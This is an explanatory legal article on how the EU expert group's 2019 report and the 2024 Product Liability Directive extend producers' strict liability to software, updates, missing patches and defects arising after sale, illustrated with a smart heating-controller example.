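# The EU Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies on producer liability for software, updates and later defects

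## The expert group and the product liability rules it examined

Product liability is the law on when the maker of a product must compensate people whom the product harms. Its common core in the European Union has been the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), or the 1985 Directive. A directive is an EU law that requires member states to write certain rules into their national law. The 1985 Directive requires them to hold producers strictly liable for defective products, so a victim can claim without proving that the producer was careless.

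In 2018 the European Commission asked a panel of experts how well existing liability law copes with AI, connected devices and other digital technologies. The panel, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, published 34 key findings in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). Key findings 13 to 15 would extend producers' strict liability to software and to what producers do with a product after selling it. The European Parliament and Council have since adopted *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the 2024 Directive, which replaces the 1985 Directive for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

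### Who wrote the report, and with what standing

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose civil liability rules for robots and AI. The Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018, with two formations. The Product Liability formation advised on the 1985 Directive. The New Technologies Formation ("the expert group") looked at liability law more widely and wrote the 2019 report. *The European Commission has launched a call for experts*, a notice from the car-parts industry association CLEPA, names the Commission departments for industry, digital networks and justice as the group's managers.

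The expert group had sixteen members, including the private lawyers Bernhard A. Koch, Ernst Karner and Christiane Wendehorst. Two organisations from the Product Liability formation, the law firm Cooley and the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, attended as observers. The group met ten times from June 2018 to May 2019. It compared national laws and worked with technical experts on use cases involving autonomous cars, smart homes, blockchain, healthcare applications, algorithmic decisions in finance and elsewhere, and drones.

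The expert group could recommend changes to any national or EU law, or something entirely new. But it had to limit itself to non-contractual liability, meaning what one person owes another for harm whether or not the two have a contract, and leave aside safety rules and technical standards. The key findings therefore deal with who pays after an accident and hardly at all with the requirements a product must meet before anyone may sell it.

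The report appeared on 21 November 2019, according to both Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, and A&O Shearman's *European Commission Publishes Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The latter's title is misleading about authorship, because a disclaimer at the front of the report attributes its views to the authors only. On 9 January 2020 Dirk Staudenmayer, who headed the contract law unit in the Commission's justice department, told the European Parliament's legal affairs committee that the report was not the Commission's official line, according to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission still used the work. Its *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published six weeks later, lists the input of its expert groups among the foundations of its liability analysis.

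### How the 1985 Directive works

Under Article 4 of the 1985 Directive, an injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. If a kettle's handle snaps and boiling water burns the owner, the owner must show that they were burned, that the handle was weaker than people are entitled to expect, and that this weakness caused the burn. The owner does not have to show how the weakness arose, and the producer is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. In the preamble, the Council called liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technical production fairly.

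Under these rules, damage covers only death, personal injury and harm to property that the victim uses mainly for private purposes, and excludes the loss of the defective product itself. Property claims are also subject to a threshold of 500 ECU, the accounting unit that preceded the euro. The expert group observed that member states never agreed on how this threshold works. A victim with a loss of 800 ECU would recover all 800 under one reading, but only the 300 above the threshold under the other.

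A product is defective when it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, how people could reasonably use it, and when it went into circulation. A better model released later does not by itself make the older one defective.

"Producer" covers the company that assembles the final product, the makers of components and raw materials, any firm that puts its own name or trade mark on the product, and anyone who imports the product into the EU for business. If nobody can identify the producer, each supplier counts as one unless it tells the victim within a reasonable time who made the product or who supplied the product to it. If several of them are liable, the victim can claim the full sum from any one.

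The 1985 directive defines a "product" as any movable thing, even one built into another object or a house, and includes electricity. It does not mention software, and lawyers disagreed about whether the definition covered it.

A product is put into circulation when the producer first supplies it for sale or use (newer EU law uses the term "placing on the market"). Courts judge what safety people could expect as of that date. The date also starts a ten-year period for each individual item. When the period ends, the victim's rights expire unless proceedings have begun, even if the defect has only just come to light. The preamble justifies this limit on the grounds that products age, safety standards rise and science advances, so liability with no time limit would be unreasonable.

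Two of the producer's defences depend on when the product went into circulation. Article 7(b) frees a producer from liability if it shows that the defect probably did not exist at that time, or that it arose later. If a repairer fits the wrong part to a sound kettle, the kettle's maker is not liable.

Article 7(e), the development-risk defence, exempts a producer from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge when the product was put into circulation could not have revealed the defect. Member states could opt out of this defence, but most kept it.

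### What the expert group thought was wrong

The expert group did not regard the 1985 Directive as a failure, and cited a Commission evaluation that had found the regime still effective after more than thirty years. But it objected that the drafters had in mind "material objects placed on the market by a one-time action of the producer", over which the producer then keeps no control. That description fits a kettle, but it fits a car badly if the manufacturer rewrites the car's software every few months.

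The mismatch appears throughout the scheme. Goods and services interact constantly in an AI system, and the experts thought it unfeasible to separate them sharply. Importers are supposed to give victims a defendant close to home, but someone who downloads an update directly from a company outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) will typically find no importer to sue. When a self-learning system takes an unpredictable decision, it is unclear whether the deviation is a defect. Even if it is, the system's opacity makes the defect harder to find and prove, and the development-risk defence may still apply. The experts also doubted whether the victim's data counted as property that a defective product could damage.

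The experts paid particular attention to what happens after a product is put into circulation. The 1985 Directive assesses liability as of that moment, so victims have no claim for anything the producer adds later through an update or upgrade, and it does not require producers to monitor what they have sold. Yet the producer of a connected device may keep changing it for years. The experts noted that the producer's control can be limited and shared when the product runs on data from other companies, learns during use or adapts to settings chosen by its owner. Key finding 14 makes liability depend on control, so these limits strongly affect how far the recommendation reaches.

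Some of the expert group's own material suggests that the gap in protection is narrower in practice than the criticism of the 1985 Directive alone implies. The group identified the gap by comparing laws and examining use cases, not by counting failed claims, and its overall conclusion was that national laws give victims "at least basic protection". In most countries, general tort law, the national rules on wrongful harm, could already make a smart-home producer liable for faulty updates or for failing to monitor its devices. Victims of a faulty update therefore usually lacked a strict liability claim but could still have other routes to compensation. Those tort claims usually require proof that the producer fell short of the proper standard of care, which can be slow and expensive to establish when the software is complicated.

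Most member states have special liability rules for motor vehicles, backed by compulsory insurance, so a person injured in a road accident typically recovers from the vehicle's keeper or insurer. Product liability usually matters only later, when the insurer tries to recover its money from the manufacturer. Most other digital systems have no such special rules, so the weaknesses of the 1985 Directive directly affect the victim.

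The expert group made three recommendations on producers. Key finding 13 is that producers' strict liability should play a key role in compensating harm from defective products and components, whether tangible or digital. Key finding 14 is that a producer should be strictly liable even for defects that appear after the product went into circulation, as long as the producer still controlled updates or upgrades, and should not be able to use the development-risk defence. Key finding 15 is that if a victim proves that a digital technology caused the harm, but proving a defect would be disproportionately difficult or costly, the producer should have to prove that there was no defect.

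In addition to producer liability, the experts proposed strict liability for the operator of certain risky technologies, such as delivery robots in public places. The operator is whoever controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from running it. This can be the owner, a company providing continuous remote support, or the producer itself.

### From the report to legislation

In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to replace the 1985 Directive and another on AI liability, which was meant to help people whose claims depend on proving that someone was at fault.

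The Commission withdrew the AI liability proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament debated global AI governance in Strasbourg, and Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, accused the two groups of living on a different planet from everyone else. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the withdrawn proposal, but national governments in the Council had been very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He argued that the 2024 Directive and the AI Act, the EU's regulation on the safety of AI systems, already covered certain aspects of liability, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI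 At Home and Abroad*.

In the best-known line of the debate, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and asked why AI companies should be treated differently. This is a weaker argument for reviving the withdrawn directive than it sounds, because the 2024 Directive already extends that kind of liability to software. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, addressed the remaining gap more directly in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Fines under the AI Act punish a violation without compensating its victims, he argued, and the withdrawal leaves the difficulties of proving fault and causation unresolved. Stanciuc reports that van Sparrentak also wants a law covering the testing and development of AI, which would go beyond product liability too. Under Article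 11 of the 2024 Directive, a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so the Directive may well not cover harm from a system still being tested.

The EU adopted the proposal to replace the 1985 Directive. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the new Directive was signed on 23 October 2024 and entered into force on 8 December 2024. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to change their laws. They may not give victims more or less protection than the 2024 Directive prescribes, except where it allows them to.

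Its published text originally applied to products placed on the market or put into service "after 9 December 2026", but the 1985 Directive was to go on governing only products from before 9 December. Neither would have covered a product first sold on that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), dated 7 May 2026, closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026". No court has applied the new rules yet, since no product comes under them before 9 December. A kettle sold on 8 December 2026 will stay under the 1985 Directive, and its owner could bring a claim under the old rules as late as December 2036.

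National legislation is uneven. The German government proposed an entirely new product liability act in the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundestag, 2026). The Bundestag scheduled the vote for 8 October 2026, according to its notice *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026). According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by an Austrian software developer, the Bundestag passed the act that day and the federal law gazette published it on 27 October.

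Austria is running late in transposing the 2024 Directive. Januschewsky found that the justice ministry's draft (151/ME), which would replace Austria's product liability act of 1988, reached parliament only on 23 October and that consultation on it closed on 12 November. By 4 December the government had still not introduced a bill. A directive binds states, and a victim generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. Until parliament acts, Austrian courts will therefore have to apply the 1988 act and read it in line with the Directive as far as the act's wording allows.

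## Treating software and digital content as products

According to *Germany*, a note from the law-firm network World Law Group, on a narrow reading of the 1985 Directive, software counted as a product only if it had some physical form, such as a CD. A downloaded program would therefore not have counted. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, acknowledged that software's status was uncertain but took the broader view that all AI systems can count as products. Bertolini knew of no litigation over advanced technological products under the 1985 Directive.

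According to the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, much of the debate was about whether software inside a device should be treated differently from other software. Embedded code was the easier case, since a kettle that overheats because of a programming error is defective however the law classifies the code. Standalone programs, data feeds and updates delivered over the internet were harder. Even if a court accepted that a download from outside the European Economic Area was a product, the victim might have had no importer to sue.

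### The argument for key finding 13

Under key finding 13, producers' strict liability would apply to both physical and digital products. The expert group thought that its three reasons for holding producers of ordinary goods strictly liable applied fully to digital goods: strict liability shares the risks and benefits of commercial production fairly, spreads the cost of an accident through the price to everyone who buys that type of product instead of leaving it with one victim, and gives producers a reason to prevent accidents.

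The evidence that product liability prevents accidents is weak. Bertolini found no sign that it makes producers invest more in safety, and gave more credit to safety legislation and producers' concern for their reputation. The arguments about fairness and cost do not depend on changing anyone's behaviour. Bertolini accepts that manufacturers are best placed to manage the cost of accidents, since they can insure against it and pass the premium on to buyers.

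Those premiums could rise noticeably. ECIPE's *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a think tank's critique of the reform, cites a rough Commission estimate that companies' liability premiums would rise by 25% on average. That figure also reflects compensating more kinds of damage and easing the burden of proof, so the share due to covering standalone software is unknown. Some increase is to be expected when costs are spread through insurance.

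The experts also relied on functional equivalence, the principle that victims of digital technology should receive the same compensation as victims of a conventional means of doing the same job. In one of their examples, a surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction. The hospital would have to pay for comparable misconduct by a human surgeon, so leaving the robot's patient with nothing would be inconsistent. The experts applied the same reasoning to products, because digital content now does many jobs that physical objects did in 1985. If a kettle's automatic switch-off fails and starts a fire, the owner should have the same claim whether the switch-off relied on a metal strip that bends in the heat or a program that reads a sensor.

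The principle gives less guidance when software takes over work from both objects and people. A symptom-checking app does part of a thermometer's job and part of a doctor's. The thermometer's maker is strictly liable for defects, but a doctor is usually liable only for carelessness, so the liability of the app's maker depends on which comparison one chooses.

The experts thought the case for liability was even stronger for the digital elements of other products, and gave three examples:

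- a control app that the user downloads to a smartphone separately from the device
- an over-the-air update, such as a security update, that arrives after the sale
- a digital service that runs for as long as the product is in use, such as cloud navigation

Cloud services are the furthest from the 1985 Product Liability Directive's idea of a product, because the user may never receive a copy of the software.

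All three examples involve a device. Key finding 13 does not specify whether a program that runs entirely in the cloud, with no device attached, is a product in its own right. It also does not distinguish between commercial software and free software written by volunteers. The experts' explanation refers to defective "digital content", which could cover an e-book with dangerous advice as well as a program that malfunctions.

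### Wendehorst and Duller's definition of software

Christiane Wendehorst, a member of the expert group, and Yannic Duller, a researcher on her team at the University of Vienna, addressed several of these questions in *Safety and liability related aspects of software* (2021). Their guiding principles define software as both digital content and digital services. The book *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Software* reprints these principles together with the expert group's report.

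Wendehorst and Duller gave two reasons for such a broad definition. First, instructions and data are increasingly interchangeable. An electronic map, for example, is only data, but an error in it can mislead a driver just as a programming error can. Second, a program on a remote server can do the same job for its user as one on the user's own device. They therefore wanted product liability rules to cover standalone software, including cloud software and programs made for a single customer.

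They also distinguished software from physical goods because it often comes from many contributors around the world, who differ widely in size and motive. The two authors wanted exceptions for open development, or limits based on risk or producer size. They added that new rules specifically for software might be better than extending the existing ones.

### Products, components and related services in the 2024 Directive

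The European Parliament and Council extended the existing rules. Article 4(1) of the 2024 Directive adds software to the definition of a product, along with raw materials and digital manufacturing files. A digital manufacturing file is a template that controls a machine automatically, such as a design file for a 3D printer. If a part made from a faulty file breaks and injures someone, the file's commercial developer can be liable.

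The Directive does not define software. *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), published by the European Law Institute, an independent body that works on European legal development, describes this as a conscious choice. Its three main authors, Koch, Machnikowski and Wendehorst, all sat in the expert group. The European Parliament and Council gave examples of software in the preamble, including operating systems, apps and AI systems, and stated that software is a product whether it is stored on a device or accessed through the cloud. Standalone cloud software is therefore covered, and its developer counts as the manufacturer.

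Digital elements of other products can count as components. Article 4(4) defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, that is part of a product or connected to it. This includes a "related service", which Article 4(3) defines as a digital service without which the product could not perform one or more of its functions. A control app or an update can therefore be a component of the device. The preamble lists the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a related service. Internet access is not a related service, because manufacturers do not control it, but a product that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection may be defective.

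Article 8(1) makes the device's manufacturer liable for a defective component if the manufacturer controlled its integration or connection. The component's maker is liable too if the component made the device defective, and the victim can claim the full sum from either. Control extends to components from other companies if the manufacturer authorises or consents to them. According to the preamble, recommending certain brands is not consent. Wendehorst and Duller's principles would have gone further, making a producer responsible for software that its device needs if the producer described that software as suitable, whoever supplies it. In case of doubt, the law would presume that the producer had done so.

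The Directive only partly solves the problem of the missing importer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its authorised representative in the EU or, if there is neither a representative nor an importer, a fulfilment service provider. Fulfilment service providers are companies that offer at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, and a download requires none of these. Online platforms can be liable under certain conditions. Someone who downloads a program from a non-EU developer's own website may still be able to sue only that developer.

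### Free and open-source software

Anyone may read, use, change and pass on open-source software. Article 2(2) of the 2024 Directive excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Parliament and Council said this was to avoid hampering innovation and research. The expert group's reasons for strict liability also support the exclusion, since volunteers don't profit from the risk and have no buyers among whom to spread the cost.

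The exemption depends on how the developer supplies the software. The Directive applies if the developer charges a price, or asks for personal data and uses it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Contributing code to a project or placing it in an open repository does not count as supplying a product unless done as part of a commercial activity.

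If a kettle manufacturer builds volunteers' code into its product, the manufacturer, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in the code. This protects the kettle's owner, but a person who installs a volunteer's program directly has no claim against anyone under the Directive.

Small commercial developers get more limited protection. Suppose the kettle manufacturer buys its software from a small company and compensates a victim. Under Article 12(2), it cannot recover that money from the software company if it waived the right to do so by contract and the company was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. The waiver affects only the two businesses, so the victim can still sue the software company directly.

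### Software, services and information

The preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, including the content of e-books and media files and "the mere source code of software". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) had reached a similar result for print. An Austrian newspaper column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. One reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction, according to reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ*. The Court held that the inaccurate article did not make the newspaper a defective product, so the publisher was not strictly liable.

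A chatbot is harder to classify because it composes its advice. The European Law Institute would distinguish between information that a system merely displays and information that its own functions produce. Under this distinction, a social media platform that shows a user's post about the horseradish remedy unchanged, with the wrong treatment time, should be in the same position as the newspaper. If the platform's AI writes a recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong, the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. The same applies if there are many correct posts and the algorithm picks the wrong one because of faulty training.

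The chatbot must also be a product, not a service, because the Directive still does not cover services as such. The institute compares the owner of a car, who uses a product, with a taxi passenger, who receives a service. To decide who is using software, it would ask who chose it for the task, who decides when to run it, who enters the input and who would be the first to check the output. A person who talks to a companion chatbot does all of these, so the chatbot is a product. If it encourages suicide and the user is injured in an attempt, its provider could be liable. When a hospital uses an AI system to look for cancer in tissue samples, the hospital is the user. The developer has supplied a product, but the hospital's interpretation of the results is a service to the patient.

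The institute offers this test only tentatively, until the Court of Justice rules. Its distinction between displaying and generating information does not appear in the Directive, and a chatbot provider could argue that every answer is information and therefore excluded. The distinction is also hard to reconcile with functional equivalence. A person who follows a wrong remedy could claim without proving fault if it came from a chatbot, but not if it came from a newspaper. If a chatbot repeats a newspaper's misprint, the outcome might depend on whether it quoted or paraphrased the article.

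Even if the chatbot is a product, the victim can claim only if it is defective and the damage is of a type that the Directive covers. National courts will have to decide what safety the public can expect from a chatbot's advice. Medically recognised damage to psychological health counts as personal injury, while milder anxiety does not.

### Whether one set of rules can cover such different technologies

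Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) argue in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" is too varied a category for common liability rules. The category has no clear boundary, they write, partly because people tend to stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace. The technologies in it also raise different problems. A robotic prosthesis is meant to follow its wearer's commands smoothly, while other systems act with considerable autonomy. Existing law has separate rules for medical malpractice, traffic accidents and financial intermediaries, and Bertolini and Episcopo do not think these rules should be merged just because all these fields now use AI.

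The expert group had partly conceded this in key finding 4, where it stated that no single solution can suit the entire spectrum of risks. Bertolini and Episcopo acknowledge that the group criticises one-size-fits-all solutions, but argue that it contradicts itself by sorting technologies only into high and low risk.

That objection is stronger against the proposals on operators, which depend on this division, than against key finding 13. Product liability already applied to goods as different as kettles and medicines, with a safety standard based on what people can expect of each. Extending it to software does not require a definition of AI. Key findings 14 and 15 are more open to the objection because both apply specifically to "emerging digital technologies". The 2024 Directive avoids the problem by covering software in general.

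Bertolini and Episcopo also doubt that victims would use general rules much. They say claimants have relied on the 1985 Directive mainly when products were simple, losses were large or the parties were sophisticated, and have often preferred national contract or tort law. In the 2025 study for the Parliament, Bertolini argues that adding software to the definition of a product leaves the main obstacles in place. Claimants still have to prove that the product was unsafe, and courts may treat a wrong diagnosis by medical software as poor performance rather than a safety failure. The 2024 Directive still excludes the loss of the defective product itself, which may be the largest loss when an autonomous machine is wrecked.

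Bertolini therefore recommends a separate strict liability regime for high-risk AI, under which a single operator would pay whether or not the system was defective. The study defines the operator much as the expert group did.

The worry about medical software may be overstated. The European Law Institute treats a consumer app that misses a skin cancer as a product, and leaves national courts to decide whether the public can expect it to be error-free. But if a court finds that the app was as safe as people could expect, the patient gets no compensation under the 2024 Directive. Under Bertolini's proposal, the patient could still get compensation if the app counted as high-risk AI.

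## Liability for defects that arise after sale

The 1985 Directive gives victims no strict liability claim for a defect that the producer introduces after a product goes into circulation. In key finding 14, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended extending strict liability to defects that appear in emerging digital technologies after that point, provided that the producer still controlled updates or upgrades.

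A defect can appear after sale because it was hidden or because it did not exist yet. Producers were already liable for hidden defects under the 1985 Directive, unless the development-risk defence applied. The experts mostly discuss new defects, which arise because the producer interferes with a product already in use or fails to interfere. The defect must still make the product unsafe, so an update that merely makes a device slower would not lead to liability.

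The producer is liable for these defects because it still controls the product, and only for those that arise while it does. A producer that can still change a product's software can make the product safer or more dangerous, much as it could before the sale. Once it can no longer do so, it is in the same position as the maker of an ordinary kettle. Key finding 14 does not define control, but the experts explained that the producer, or a third party acting on its behalf, must remain in charge of providing updates or digital services.

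### Faulty additions and missing updates

The experts described two routes to liability for later defects. The first applies when someone provides a defective digital component, content or service for the product after it goes into circulation, with the producer's assent, even if the producer did not create it. For example, if a heating controller uses another company's weather data and the producer approved the connection, the producer would be liable when an error in the data makes the controller dangerous.

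The producer would also be liable if it failed to provide an update or digital service that the product needed to stay as safe as people could expect, but only "within the time period for which the producer is obliged to provide such updates". The victim therefore has to rely on a duty to update found elsewhere in the law.

The report's executive summary is narrower, mentioning only defects caused by changes made to the product under the producer's control. This wording does not cover a producer's failure to issue a security patch. The difference probably comes from shortening the text, since the detailed explanation clearly includes failures to act.

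Neither version clearly covers a product that changes by learning. A heating controller, for example, might adapt to a household's habits and gradually start running the boiler at unsafe temperatures, without any update. Under the summary, it is debatable whether the producer controlled that change. Key finding 14 itself fits better, because it requires only that the producer still controlled updates, not that an update caused the defect. But the learned behaviour is not a faulty addition, and it counts as a missing update only if the producer had a duty to correct it. The experts recognised that a defect may result from a product's evolution within a framework that the manufacturer did not design in detail, though they said this about the development-risk defence.

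A victim could also argue that the controller was badly designed from the start. *Producer Liability for AI-Based Technologies in the European Union* (Navas, 2020) would treat an AI system's unpredictable deviation as a design defect if the designers had not allowed for it. A design defect exists at the time of sale, so the victim would not need to rely on key finding 14.

Article 7(2)(c) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires courts assessing a product's safety to consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

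### Where a duty to supply updates comes from

The experts pointed to two EU directives from 2019 that address missing updates. Directive 2019/771 makes sellers responsible for the digital elements of their goods, including updates for as long as the consumer can reasonably expect them. Directive 2019/770 has similar rules for digital content and services.

The experts acknowledged that the two directives rest on different grounds from product liability. The directives bind the seller or trader who has a contract with the consumer. If a shop sells a heating controller, for example, it owes the buyer updates that only the producer can write. A guest injured in a fire caused by the controller has no contract with the shop. The directives therefore support the idea that updates are part of what a consumer buys, but they do not by themselves give the producer a duty to provide updates, which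 the experts require before holding it liable for a missing one.

Article 13(8) of the Cyber Resilience Act, a European Union regulation on the security of products with digital elements, requires manufacturers to deal with a product's vulnerabilities throughout a support period. This period must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product, and it must last at least five years unless the expected period of use is shorter. A manufacturer that supports a heating controller for only five years might therefore breach the Act if people normally keep such controllers for twelve.

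At the time of purchase, the manufacturer must state the month and year in which support ends. It must keep each security update available for at least ten years after release, or until the support period ends if that is later. A manufacturer that has released substantially modified versions of a software product may fix vulnerabilities in the latest version only, provided that users of older versions can switch to it free of charge and without paying for new hardware.

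These duties concern cybersecurity, so the Act may not require a fix if a controller overheats because of a programming error that no attacker could exploit. The Act also excludes medical devices and most motor vehicles, which have their own rules. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's July 2026 notice, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The 2024 Directive will already cover products sold in the year before that date.

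### Control under the 2024 Directive

Article 11(1)(c) of the 2024 Directive keeps the old defence for defects that arise after sale. Article 11(2) removes it where the manufacturer had control over the cause of the defect, and that cause was:

- a related service, such as a live data feed that the product needs to work
- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety
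- a substantial modification of the product

The victim still has to prove the claim, and the manufacturer keeps its other defences, so the manufacturer is not liable for every accident after an update.

Article 4(5) defines control in two parts. A manufacturer has control if it supplies a component or modifies the product, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply updates, directly or through a third party. The article has no "and" or "or" between the two parts, but EU legislators explained in the preamble that a product remains within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still update it.

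The Directive goes further than the expert group here. Under the report, a producer would be liable for a missing update only while it had a duty to supply one. The Directive requires only that the manufacturer could have supplied the update and that the product needed it to remain safe, so liability does not automatically end with the support period. The Directive also applies to all products, while key finding 14 covers only emerging digital technologies.

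The two parts of the definition can conflict. A manufacturer that can update a controller has control over it, but should not therefore be responsible for every program the owner installs. Under the preamble, software is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplied it, authorised it or consented to it. In one example, a manufacturer presents a smart television as including a video app, which the buyer has to download from another company's website. If the app is defective, the television manufacturer is liable alongside the app's manufacturer.

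Control also affects the standard of safety. Under Article 7(2)(e), if the manufacturer retains control of a product after sale, courts assess its safety as of the moment it left the manufacturer's control. A controller that the manufacturer can still update in 2032 may therefore have to meet the safety expectations of 2032 rather than those of the year it went on sale. If the manufacturer still has control when an accident happens, the relevant date is presumably the date of the accident, although the article does not address this directly.

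Article 7(3) limits this rule. It extends the old principle that a better product does not in itself make an earlier one defective, so that the principle also covers updates. Without this limit, releasing a security patch could amount to admitting that every earlier version was defective, which would discourage manufacturers from releasing patches.

Making liability depend on a manufacturer's ability to supply updates also gives it an incentive to give up that ability. A manufacturer that shuts down its update servers may argue that it no longer controls the product and so cannot be liable for missing updates. The Directive does not specify whether a manufacturer that deliberately gives up control remains liable. The Cyber Resilience Act makes it harder to give up control during the support period, but not afterwards.

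### Users who do not install updates

The preamble to the 2024 Directive states that the Directive imposes no obligation to provide updates. A user can rely on it to claim compensation once a missing patch has caused damage, but not to demand the patch. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble likewise places the duty to supply security updates in the Act, and liability for damage caused by a lack of them in the Directive.

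Under the preamble, a manufacturer that supplies an update should not be liable for the missing update if the owner does not install it, because installation is beyond the manufacturer's control. This reasoning is weaker for a device that installs updates automatically, because the manufacturer also controls installation. Separately, Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault, for example by negligently ignoring an update that would have prevented the damage.

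The position of other victims is less clear. Suppose an owner ignores a security update, an attacker takes over the heating controller, and the fire spreads to a neighbour's flat. Under Article 13(1), the conduct of third parties, such as the attacker and the owner, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the neighbour, who did nothing wrong. But that rule matters only if the manufacturer is liable in the first place. The neighbour can recover in full if the controller was already defective when it went on sale, but may have no claim against the manufacturer if the only defect was the lack of an update that the manufacturer had offered.

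### Substantial modifications and older products

Some updates change a product so much that the law treats it as a new one. Under Article 4(18) of the 2024 Directive, product safety rules determine which modifications are substantial. If those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

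According to the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers cybersecurity, a patch that fixes a known vulnerability is not a substantial modification if it leaves the product's intended purpose unchanged. Adding new icons or languages generally isn't one either. A new feature can be one if it changes the product's original functions and gives attackers more ways in. The European Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 also addresses what counts as a substantial modification.

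The 2024 Directive makes manufacturers liable for later defects, but victims' rights usually expire ten years after the original sale, or 25 years if an injury is slow to emerge. The period restarts after a substantial modification but not after an ordinary update. If a manufacturer sends out a faulty minor update nine and a half years after the sale, a victim will therefore usually have at most six months to bring a claim.

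Article 21 of the 2024 Directive keeps products that went on the market before 9 December 2026 under the 1985 Directive, and a routine update in 2027 does not change that. If the update substantially modifies the product, however, the preamble treats the product as supplied anew at that moment, so the 2024 Directive probably applies. An AI system's continuous learning can also amount to a substantial modification.

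Victims of a faulty routine update to an older product might also argue that, because software is now a product, the update is itself a product first supplied in 2027. Navas proposed a similar reading of the 1985 Directive, in which each update has its own date of circulation. But the 2024 Directive describes updates as components of the product they change, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether an update can be both a product and a component.

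Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others becomes liable as a manufacturer. They can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect.

### Example: a heating controller that causes a fire

In this example, a manufacturer places a smart heating controller on the market on 3 January 2028, and a shop sells it to a homeowner the same day. The support period lawfully ends in January 2033. The controller later overheats a boiler, causing a fire that injures the owner. The table compares five possible causes. The 1985 Directive will not apply to a product sold in 2028, so its column shows what would have happened under the old rules. In the missing-patch cases, the controller was secure enough by the standards of January 2028, but attackers later discovered a new way to disable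 its temperature limit.

| Cause of the fire | 1985 Directive | Expert group's report | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug present at sale | Liable, unless the development-risk defence succeeds | Liable | Liable, unless the development-risk defence succeeds |
| A faulty update in February 2029 (month 14) | Probably not liable, because the defect arose after sale | Liable | Liable |
| A missing patch in June 2030 (month 30), during the support period | Not liable | Liable, because the producer had to supply the patch | Liable, if the producer could have supplied the patch and safety required it |
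| A missing patch in March 2034, after support has ended | Not liable | Probably not liable, because the duty to supply patches has ended | Possibly liable, if the producer could still have supplied the patch |
| An add-on that the producer never approved | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable for the add-on, though its developer may be |

If a court accepted Navas's view that the 2029 update was itself a product, the result under the 1985 Directive would change. In either case, the owner might have had a fault-based claim under national law.

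The fire in 2034 is the hardest case. Under the 2024 Directive, the owner would argue that the manufacturer still had working update servers and knew about the attack. The manufacturer would reply that it had disclosed the end date at purchase, so nobody could expect patches in 2034. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, so disclosure helps its case but may not be decisive. According to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The owner would also have to sue by January 2038, when the ten-year period ends.

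An unapproved add-on does not always free the manufacturer from liability. Under Article 7(2)(d), courts consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the controller. If any add-on could easily switch off the temperature limit, the controller itself may have been defective, and the manufacturer would then be liable for its own poor design.

### The duty to monitor products

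Key finding 17(b) would require producers to monitor their products adequately after putting them into circulation. A producer that breached this duty would be liable only if it was at fault. The expert group wanted this fault-based liability, which already exists in many countries, to supplement strict liability. The group thought the duty especially important for digital technologies because these technologies depend on a wider digital environment where new malware keeps emerging.

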